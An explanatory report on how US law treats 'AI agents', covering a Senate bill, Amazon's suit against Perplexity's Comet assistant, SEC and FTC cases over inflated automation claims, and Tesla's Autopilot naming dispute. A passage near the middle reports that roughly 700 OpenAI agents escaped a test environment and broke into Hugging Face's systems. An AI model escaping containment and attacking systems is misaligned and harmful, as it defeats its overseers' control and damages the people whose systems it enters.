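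A broad definition of "agent" has heavier consequences in the draft AI AGENT Act than in E-SIGN. The draft counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers. A hobbyist with a twenty-line script that posts photos to a social network would have to register before using the new interface, and the script would owe its author a duty of loyalty. The FTC could reduce the burden by keeping the registration terms simple. It could also set special terms for particular commercial settings, which would let it treat a photo script more leniently than software with access to a bank account.

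The bill's definition of a custodial user agent also includes transparency and limited scope. Software that hid what it was doing would therefore arguably fall outside the definition and not owe the duties of a custodial user agent. The platform could keep it out, but a user whose data it misused would have to rely on other laws. The drafters could avoid this by defining the agent by the user's authorisation alone and making transparency a duty.

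Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, with no co-sponsors, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (US Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The introduced version seems to have kept the definition. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes "custodial user agents" as users' authorised representatives and mentions no change, though a summary could miss a small change in wording. The bill was pending in committee when the firm wrote in July, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

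Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when it acts without authority. In the firm's example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a room that costs much more than they expected. The bill would require the agent to respect the user's reasonable expectations, but it wouldn't settle whether the user owes the hotel for the room. E-SIGN left the same question open in 2000, when programs had far less room to misunderstand an instruction.

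### Amazon's demand that Comet identify itself

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. The technical blog Educated Guesswork explains that such assistants act as the user and work through the same links, buttons and forms. A website therefore needs no special features to support one, and the user can use one there whether or not the site approves.

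Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. "User agent" was a technical name for a browser long before anyone sold AI agents. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

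Amazon says in its complaint that it "requires all AI agents to act transparently" in its store, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. It alleges that a Perplexity executive, Shevelenko, falsely claimed that Comet was not "agentic", although Perplexity marketed it as agentic. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and says Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that bypassed it.

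If Amazon is right about the executive's claim, Perplexity used the word "agent" to attract customers and dropped it when a duty depended on it. LaCroix and colleagues gave no example of a vendor retreating from the word when challenged, and this would be close to one. Amazon's account is still an allegation by an opponent in a lawsuit. The dispute also shows that a private company's rules can give the term "AI agent" legal consequences, even where no legislature has defined it.

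In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter of 31 October, Amazon accused Perplexity of using Comet's agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. According to the trade publication CX Dive, Perplexity replied in a public post that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", or to have an assistant or employee act for you.

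Both companies have money at stake. Amazon says agents may put customers' data at risk and make shopping worse for them. But an agent that goes straight to a product can also ignore advertisements, and Perplexity has complained about "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards" shoppers with (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Perplexity would find it hard to sell a shopping assistant that the largest shops block.

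### The rulings

On 9 March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet to buy from Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026)). Temporary stays kept the order from taking effect during Perplexity's appeal.

An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, worked against Perplexity. Power Ventures ran a website that collected people's Facebook information with their consent, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that continuing violated the CFAA because the users' permission wasn't enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. If Perplexity was accessing Amazon through Comet's assistant, the same reasoning would apply, even if customers had willingly sent the assistant there.

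Perplexity argued that only Comet's users, and not the company, had accessed Amazon's servers. The Ninth Circuit agreed on 4 August and cancelled the order. It reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" gains unauthorised access, meaning a person or an organisation, and that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user had therefore accessed Amazon's computers, working through their own computer, whereas in *Power Ventures* the company itself had gained access. The California claim failed for largely the same reasons.

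The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for using agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that the order "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

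The assistant is a tool, but that doesn't establish whose tool it is. Ropes & Gray describes it as relying on both the user's direction and instructions from a server. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, says that users operate it, and the judges praised EFF's technical explanation. If another company ran the whole browser on its own servers and showed the user only the result, those servers would contact Amazon directly. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning might not protect that company, even though the user would have typed the same request.

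The Ninth Circuit limited its holding to access under the CFAA on the facts before it, writing that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. The court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider on 18 August. It argued that website owners should set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems, and that the judges had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision (MLex (2026)). The court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law (Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's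 own servers did. If the trial judge accepts new evidence about the servers, the question of who accessed Amazon's store may reopen.

Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, that September. Muse's users saw a notice saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Perplexity won on the ground that the user was the one shopping, which made the user's own contract with Amazon more important. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Suing customers would be unpopular, but Amazon could easily close their accounts instead.

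### How each side uses "agent"

Amazon and Perplexity both publicly describe the software as the customer's delegate, and each draws on the part of agency law that supports its position. Perplexity argues that if you may shop at Amazon, an assistant you send may too. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which also buy on a customer's behalf. Amazon says such apps should "operate openly" and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

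This comparison favors Amazon. A principal can delegate only the rights they have, and a customer whose contract forbids shopping agents has no contractual right to send one. Shops are also generally free to refuse a customer's representative. Perplexity could argue that a shop as large as Amazon should have less freedom to refuse, but that is more an argument for a new law, such as Warner's bill, than a consequence of the word "agent".

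Agency law helps Amazon less on disclosure, because its long-standing rules usually allow agents to hide whom they represent. Amazon can see whose account Comet is using, but not that software is operating it. Under the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 of the AI Act, agents should disclose both that they are AI and whom they represent, but only when they deal with people, and Comet mostly deals with a website.

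In court, neither company kept to its public description of the agent. Amazon was suing Perplexity, so it had to show that the agent was Perplexity's. Perplexity argued that the agent was just a tool the customer was using, not a delegate. That would shift responsibility to the customer, much as Air Canada had tried to shift it to its chatbot. The Ninth Circuit accepted Perplexity's argument, but only for computer-access law.

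The AI AGENT Act would give each side some of what it wants. Perplexity would gain a right of access that Amazon couldn't simply refuse, and Amazon would know which visitors were agents and could exclude unregistered ones. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't deal with an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user. Under the bill, agents would use a separate entry point. Comet in its present form doesn't use one, so the two companies could still dispute its access through the user's browser.

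### The test products, and agents nobody authorised

Hendrickson describes the products that Amazon expects to operate openly as outside applications that offer to buy things for customers. The last column below applies that description.

| Product | Electronic agent (E-SIGN and UETA) | Custodial user agent (June draft) | Amazon's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice bot | Yes: copies amounts unattended | No: uses no large platform | No: buys nothing |
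| Document chatbot | Yes: answers unattended | No: uses no large platform | No: buys nothing |
| Refund chatbot | Yes: issues small refunds unattended | No: acts for the shop, not for a platform's user | No: buys nothing |
| Shopping browser agent | Yes | Disputed: one request may not be a documented, limited authorisation | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes | Only if its user authorises it to use a large platform | Only if it shops for its user |

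The refund chatbot is easy to classify under these definitions because it clearly works for the shop. The definitions depend little on ability. The invoice bot, for example, could become a custodial user agent without any change in its intelligence if its owner authorised it to collect invoices from an account on a very large shopping site.

Definitions based on a user's authority work badly for software that acts without that authority. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack. Warner cited the incident when presenting the AI AGENT Act, but the bill's duties of care and loyalty would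 not have covered those agents. They would not have been custodial user agents, because no user had authorised them to deal with Hugging Face on the user's behalf. Another bill in Warner's package, the Secure AI Development Act, addresses the problem more directly, because it would require developers to test advanced models securely before release, regardless of whom the models later act for.

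## Overstated claims: securities and consumer-protection enforcement

A company that exaggerates what its software can do may break US law whether or not the software is an agent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors from such claims, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects customers. Neither needs an official definition of "agent", because both compare what the company led people to believe with what was true.

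### What each agency must prove

Securities law prohibits false statements of "material fact" and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Carelessness is enough to violate section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, but under Rule 10b-5 the SEC must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about it.

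The main provision protecting customers is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive practices. The law firm Reed Smith's note *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes deception as a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect their decisions. Advertisers also need substantiation, meaning a reasonable basis for a factual claim when they make it. A vendor that guesses, without measuring, that its chatbot settles 80% of complaints can break this rule even if the guess is right.

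Securities law and consumer-protection law both allow puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it as fact. An example is calling a product "the future of customer service." The term "AI agent" is harder to classify because it sounds like a description but has no settled meaning.

### Air AI's replacement for sales staff

The FTC's case against Air AI, an Arizona company, comes closest to being about AI agents. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) describes phone-calling software that would supposedly replace sales representatives with AI agents. Air AI said the software could hold phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes, "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications" and "do the entire job of a full time agent". In the last phrase, "agent" means a human employee.

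The FTC alleged that the software often couldn't place a call, book an appointment or record an email address. Buyers had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask. One buyer spent months building a test agent to answer questions about a building company's floor plans. The agent read aloud parts of the script it wasn't supposed to say, hung up on people moments after they answered, and made up replies to questions the buyer hadn't covered.

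The prewritten answers suggest conventional automation with a new label, but a plain script can't make up a reply. The FTC didn't need to decide whether the product was conventional automation, and it called the failed product an "AI agent" in its complaint. Software can fit most definitions of an agent and still not do what its seller promised.

The claims about the software's abilities also played a smaller part in the case than they might seem to. The two counts under section 5 concern Air AI's promises of large earnings and its refund guarantee, which it rarely honoured. A third count does cover the software's abilities, because it relies on the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which prohibits misrepresenting a product's performance or "central characteristics". The fourth concerns licences to resell the software, which cost up to $100,000. Sellers of such business opportunities must hold written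 evidence for any earnings they promise. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that had suggested the FTC might pursue claims about agentic AI or productivity, described the case as part of the FTC's action against exaggerated AI claims. That is fair, but the FTC could have brought most of the same case against a company whose product had nothing to do with AI.

Customers paid Air AI roughly $19 million. The company and its owners agreed to a settlement, which AI Law Wiki's *News FTC Air AI Settlement 2026* (2026) dates to 24 March 2026. According to the FTC, the proposed order includes an $18 million judgment but suspends most of it because the defendants can't pay. They must hand over $50,000, about a quarter of one per cent of what customers spent. The order also bans them from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any other product. It has the force of law once a federal judge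 signs it.

### Presto's "non-intervention" rate

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) explains how the original version of the company's own technology worked:

1. Software converted the customer's speech to text.
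2. A worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order.
3. Software converted a confirmation to speech and played it to the customer.

Every customer order needed a human worker. A more advanced version that Presto began to pilot in June 2023 still needed one about 70% of the time. The SEC's order uses the word "agents" only for these workers, whom it calls "human agents".

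Presto had also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order typed in by a contractor abroad counted as a success, but investors naturally took the rates to mean that no person was involved. In January 2023 an executive complained that Presto was quoting 95% accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". That December, Presto disclosed that its average by the same measure was 85%.

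Presto also misled investors about who owned the technology. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on a supplier's technology, which Presto's filings called "our technology". To show that these facts were material, the SEC cited a stock analyst who had not known the extent of human involvement and would have considered it when rating the shares.

The SEC found that Presto had violated section 17(a)(2) and rules requiring accurate reporting and procedures to check its disclosures. In January 2025, Presto agreed to an order to stop violating these provisions, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine after considering the company's finances and cooperation. A week before the order, Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors had bought its assets and would expand the drive-through business as a private company.

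### Nate's shopping app

Nate pitched investors a product much like the shopping browser agent. The company's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million for an app that would supposedly complete purchases on any shop's website. An early investor presentation called it "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere".

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked in February 2020 how often a person had to step in, and Saniger replied that the automated part succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The SEC alleges that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, were placing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Trying the product didn't protect investors, because engineers stood by during demonstrations to complete the purchases and had a list of potential investors'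 e-mail addresses so they could handle those orders promptly.

Later in 2021, Nate began to complete a significant share of its orders with bots. The SEC alleges that even these fell short of the neural networks (software that learns from examples) Saniger had promised, which could use websites as consumers do, because each bot worked only on particular sites for which it needed specific training. This part of the case is closest to agent washing in Gartner's sense, since it contrasts limited automation with the more capable system that investors thought they were funding. The SEC needed no technical standard to draw this contrast, because Saniger's own presentation had warned that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product or changes its design.

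The difference matters to investors because it affects how far a business can grow. A company whose software can read any shop's website can add thousands of shops cheaply, while one that relies on bots or contractors has to pay for more labour as it adds shops.

The SEC sued Saniger in April 2025 under section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5, alleging that he made the false statements knowingly or recklessly. It wants him to give up any profits, pay penalties and stay out of public company management. The Justice Department brought criminal charges over the same conduct. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and no verdict has emerged since. Unlike the SEC's findings about Presto, these remain disputed allegations.

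### No case yet about the word

No US enforcement action from 2026 appears to have depended on whether a product was really an agent. Baker McKenzie wrote that summer that few US laws or court decisions mention AI agents explicitly. In August the SEC settled with a start-up (*GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026), but the allegations concerned the company's projected revenue, valuation and customer demand, which any start-up could misstate.

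The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) doesn't fill the gap. The FTC proposed it in July, mainly to target AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers towards ideological aims. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts it with the FTC's earlier work on exaggerated capabilities. Public comments closed on 31 July, and no final version seems to have appeared. Even a final version would carry limited weight, since policy statements are normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

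Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, an AI system's ordinary mistakes don't violate section 5 by themselves, but overstating how rarely they happen could. For agents, this means that a refund chatbot that sometimes pays the wrong customer is not evidence of deception unless its maker has said or implied that such errors are rare.

In a comment on the proposal for the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) points out that the FTC's existing policy on deception requires outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand a claim when it is only implied and its meaning isn't evident. A case based on the label "AI agent" alone would need such evidence. If a survey found that most small shopkeepers think an "AI agent" handles refunds without staff, the FTC could argue that calling a product an agent promised that ability. Without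 such a survey, the vendor could point to Microsoft's broad definition.

Companies further up the supply chain can also be liable. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC has recently revived the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine and charged vendors that supplied others with deceptive marketing materials. If the refund chatbot's maker gave resellers a brochure advertising that the chatbot needs no supervision, the maker might be liable for the brochure even if it never spoke to the shops that bought the product.

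### Why specific claims carry more risk

The fullest legal discussion of agent washing is *Agent Washing*, by Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel, three partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. They call the term "agent" "unusually elastic", since it can mean anything from a chatbot that makes one tool call to a system that plans and acts across a company's software. Vendors like that ambiguity, but they also feel pressure to claim measurable results, and those claims are easier to disprove. An investor can hardly test whether a model "assists with analysis", but if a company says its agent "handles onboarding", anyone with access to the records can check whether it does, how often it fails and how much of the work people do.

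The Presto, Nate and Kubient cases support this argument. In the first two, the SEC relied heavily on percentages and on statements that no person was involved. According to Quinn Emanuel, the advertising technology company Kubient told investors that its AI had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, although the SEC said the company had analysed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty and received a prison sentence of a year and a day.

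Chandrasekhar and colleagues also count failing to disclose risks as agent washing. A company may use real agents but present them as more mature or better controlled than they are, without disclosing that they produce false information, leave poor records or depend on human review. This is a sound warning about liability, but it stretches Gartner's term because the product really is an agent.

The lawyers' advice on vocabulary is less convincing. They treat "AI agent", "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as three distinct concepts (one system, several systems, and the broader category) and warn that mixing them up may mislead investors. NIST and the OECD each use the terms differently, so a careful company could follow either and still be imprecise by the lawyers' standard. It also seems unlikely that an investor would lose money because a company wrote "AI agents" instead of "AI agent". The lawyers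 give more useful advice when they tell companies to keep test results and deployment records for every claim, and not to advertise "autonomous execution" if a person has to approve the action.

### Two claims for the refund chatbot

Suppose the refund chatbot's maker advertises it with the sentence "Our AI agent transforms customer service." Almost nothing could refute this, since "transforms" is puffery. Proof that people were secretly writing every reply would, as it would for Presto or Nate. If ordinary code, not the model, decided on the refunds, the chatbot would fail OpenAI's definition of an agent, but that probably wouldn't refute the advertisement, because a shop that receives the refund service it expected has lost nothing.

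Now suppose the maker says, "Our AI agent settles 80% of refund requests under $100 without human involvement." The chatbot's logs and the contractors' time sheets could show that this claim is false. An investigator might find the following in a month with 1,000 such requests.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The chatbot paid or refused the refund by itself | 300 |
| A contractor working for the maker decided | 350 |
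| The customer gave up before getting an answer | 150 |
| The shop's own staff took over | 200 |

The maker reaches 80% by counting every request that the shop's staff didn't have to handle, including those that contractors handled and those that customers abandoned. The true figure, which excludes both, is 30%. Presto's "non-intervention" rate also counted contractors' work as if no human had been involved. A buyer can check a precise percentage only if the seller states what it counts, and should ask about contractors before asking whether the product is an agent.

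An omission could mislead investors even if the 80% figure were accurate. Suppose the maker knows that customers can trick the chatbot into refunding goods they never returned. Section 17(a)(2) covers an omission only if it makes something the company has said misleading. If the maker has told investors that the chatbot cuts the cost of refunds, it should probably disclose the refund fraud alongside that claim, if the losses are large enough to matter. A few hundred dollars a month would not matter to a large retailer, but an unfixable flaw in a start-up's only product would. If the maker had said nothing about costs or reliability, the SEC would have a weaker case under this provision, though public companies must disclose some risks anyway.

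These rules give a cautious vendor a reason to prefer the first advertisement, because the vaguer a claim is, the less evidence the vendor needs to keep and the harder the claim is to prove false. The EU AI Act gives vendors a reason to be specific, because broad claims about what a product is for can bring it into a high-risk category. In the United States, buyers have to insist on specifics themselves, for example by having the percentage and the method of counting written into the contract.

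### After the money has gone

Enforcement came late in all three cases. Saniger began seeking investment in 2019, a news report cast doubt on the technology in 2022, and Nate dissolved in January 2023. The SEC sued more than two years later, after investors had lost substantially all their money. At least four private plaintiffs sued Air AI in 2024, a year before the FTC did, and the company kept selling. Presto was still describing its product inaccurately in 2023 and had sold its assets before the SEC issued its order.

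The agencies also had evidence that a customer would rarely see, such as internal messages in which employees said the AI wasn't doing the work. A more careful company might leave no such record. If its claims were also closer to the truth, for instance if contractors handled 20% of orders and the advertisement said "largely automated", the agencies might not think the case worth bringing.

Enforcement priorities can also change. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after deciding that the order unduly burdened innovation, as JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports. An FTC official objected to condemning a service merely because people could misuse it. That objection doesn't apply to a vendor who lies about its own product, and the FTC settled with Air AI under the same administration.

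These laws also do not require anyone to make an agent safe. The maker of the coding agent could accurately advertise that it runs commands for hours without approval, and disclose that it occasionally deletes files. A customer who then lost a database would have little basis for claiming deception, because the advertisement was true.

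## Tesla Autopilot: a product name judged against a technical scale

No US enforcement case has yet depended on the meaning of the word "agent", but California has spent years arguing with Tesla over two product names. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that Tesla had misled the public by calling its driver-assistance software "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Unlike Nate's shopping app, the software did much of the work itself. The dispute was over how much of the driving the names implied it could do.

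### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 in its J3016 standard. The table follows the plain-language version in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers.

| Level | What the system does | What the driver does |
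|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | One part of the driving, such as keeping a distance from the car ahead | The rest, while supervising the system |
| 2 | Several parts at once, such as steering and speed | Watches the road and stays engaged throughout |
| 3 | All of the driving, including watching the road | Stands by to take over if the system fails or asks |
| 4 | All of the driving, but only in certain places or conditions | Nothing, within those limits |
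| 5 | All of the driving, everywhere | Nothing |

Between Levels 2 and 3, the job of watching the road passes from the person to the machine. Because the levels don't measure how well a car drives, a car that finishes a trip without help is still at Level 2 if its driver had to watch the road throughout. The California State Assembly draws its legal line in the same place, defining an "autonomous vehicle" as one with technology capable of Level 3, 4 or 5.

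Tesla sold both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving as Level 2 systems. Stanford CIS (2021), a law school centre on internet policy, disputed that classification for Full Self-Driving. It argued that the software could already drive without a person monitoring it, though not safely, and that Tesla was therefore testing an automated system on public roads with its customers as test drivers. California requires carmakers to have a permit for such tests. Classifying the software as Level 2 let Tesla avoid the permit rules, but it also made the name "Full Self-Driving" much harder to defend.

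### California's law on names

California's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5*, passed in 2022 and in force since January 2023, prohibits manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial automation feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car is autonomous, or that the feature does something it doesn't. Sellers must also give the buyer a distinct notice of what the feature can and cannot do, and must do so again when a software update adds such a feature.

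The law takes its definition of "partial driving automation" from Level 2 in the April 2021 edition of SAE's standard. That technical definition determines which products the rule covers, but whether a name breaks the rule depends on how a reasonable person would understand it. A company could presumably sell a Level 2 system as "Lane Helper" but not as "Chauffeur". To settle a case, somebody therefore has to show what ordinary drivers take the name to mean.

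The state's older rules against misleading advertising were apparently enough for the DMV to act without this law. Its case concerned advertising from 2021 and 2022, before the law took effect, and neither of its two announcements about the outcome cites the law.

### The accusations and the ruling

The California DMV began investigating in May 2021 and filed its first complaint in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). It argued that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were more than brand names because they implied that the cars would drive themselves (Tesla North's *Tesla’s Autopilot and FSD Marketing is Misleading, Says California DMV* (2022)). It also objected to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV amended its complaint in November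 2023, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*.

An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they regulate, held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and proposed a decision that November. Electrek, a news site that is openly critical of Tesla's self-driving claims, quotes the judge's findings in *FSD false advertising case*. The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge did not find "Autopilot" unambiguously false, but placed it in a "long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers while keeping some deniability. A reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need their constant attention.

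The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December that the department had adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty. The department permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term "autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended. The DMV had raised the possibility of restitution in 2023, when customers had paid $8,000 to $15,000 for Full Self-Driving, but nobody received any money because the judge found that the case had not established a measurable loss.

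Tesla complied, and on 17 February 2026 the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* confirmed that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" before the ruling. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla withdrew Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January, and now sells Full Self-Driving only by subscription, at $99 a month.

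Oddly, the name the judge had called merely ambiguous disappeared, while most of the name the judge had called false remained, with a word added in brackets.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla relied first on its disclaimers. Its website told buyers that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous" (quoted by Motor1). At a hearing in June 2024, the company's lawyers also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024). The judge later rejected a similar argument about the website's sentence on trips, because the sentence was in the present tense. Tesla has a better case on "Autopilot", which it has long compared to the system in an aircraft. The comparison is accurate for anyone who knows that a plane's autopilot also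 needs a pilot.

The company also blamed the DMV, saying it had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 and had given "implicit approval" by never objecting. The DMV was slow to act. It had once drafted a rule, reported by Teslarati, that would have kept words such as "auto-pilot" out of advertisements for cars that needed a person to monitor them. The Center for Auto Safety (2019), a consumer group, wrote to the DMV about Tesla's "deceptive statements" two years before the DMV opened an investigation. But the delay has no bearing on whether a driver who bought a car in 2021 understood the name.

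Tesla's last argument was that the state was restricting truthful speech, which the US Constitution protects. This argument requires the names to be truthful, which depends on what drivers believed.

On 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV confirmed its compliance, Tesla sued to overturn the decision. ArcaMax reports that Tesla wants the right to use both names again. Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether they had to supervise the car. But Electrek reports that a poll Tesla commissioned for the hearing found about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. No judgment in the suit is known.

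Tesla's customers have had less success than the DMV. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out an order that had let California buyers sue as a class (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The court did so because there was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. As a licensing authority, the DMV doesn't have to show what each customer read, but it couldn't get those customers their money back.

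### Whether names change what drivers believe

The best evidence on this comes from a 2018 IIHS telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, which *What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) describes as nationally representative. Each driver heard two of five Level 2 system names, chosen at random, without the carmaker's name or any description. The interviewer then asked whether various behaviours would be safe while using the system. About 800 people answered for each name. The percentages below, from *Driving Automation Research Program* (Teoh, 2019), are the shares who thought each behaviour safe.

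| Behaviour | Autopilot (Tesla) | ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | Super Cruise (Cadillac) | Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Feet away from the pedals | 37% | 30% | 37% | 25% | 25% |
| Looking at scenery | 36% | 32% | 29% | 31% | 25% |
| Texting | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

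With samples of this size, a 15-point gap on taking one's hands off the wheel is far too large to be chance, but it's less clear that the name alone caused it. Autopilot was famous by 2018, and many respondents must have known it was Tesla's and seen videos of people using it. The survey therefore measured the combined effect of the name and its reputation, which buyers in a showroom also encounter together.

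A name can also lead people to underestimate a system. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* explains that Cadillac designed Super Cruise for long stretches of hands-free driving. It was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. Yet only 27% of respondents thought hands-free driving was safe with Super Cruise, compared with 48% for Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel.

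The survey covers only what people say they believe. For the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), researchers also watched people drive. They trained 90 drivers to use the same Cadillac system. For half, the training materials called it "AutonoDrive" and stressed convenience. For the other half, they called it "DriveAssist" and stressed the driver's responsibility. Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a highway. The AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system switched itself off.

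The researchers changed the name and the emphasis together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name. It does weaken Tesla's defence based on disclaimers, because both sets of materials stated that the system could not detect certain hazards, such as a construction worker in the road, and the AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that it could.

Drivers may misunderstand official terms too. In *Drivers’ Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated 13 terms by how much of the driving each seemed to assign to the vehicle. Several of the ratings didn't match the terms' technical definitions.

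### What is known about the word "agent"

No study seems to have isolated the effect of the word "agent" in this way. In the closest one, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), Shome, Krishnan and Das collected 102 products marketed as agents and sorted the advertised uses into three groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides, and research or advice. They then watched 31 people who were new to agents attempt simple tasks of these kinds with OpenAI's Operator and a rival, Manus.

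Most participants liked the products and finished the tasks reasonably well, but many misjudged what the agents could do. Some expected too little. They typed only the first step of a job, meaning to give the second later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. One assumed the agent would need source material for a presentation and was delighted when it did the research itself. Others expected too much. When Operator asked people making slides to take over the browser and sign in to Google, some thought it was asking them to make the slides, and one complained, "You're throwing the job back at me."

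Shome and colleagues call these problems "expectation failures", measured against what the industry advertises. Lassiter and Bent go further and cite the study as evidence that the lack of a clear definition influences users' expectations and trust. The study can't support that claim, because every participant used a product that really was an agent and none used the same product under another name. It also had no chatbot for comparison, as Shome and colleagues point out. A confusing interface could explain much of what they saw.

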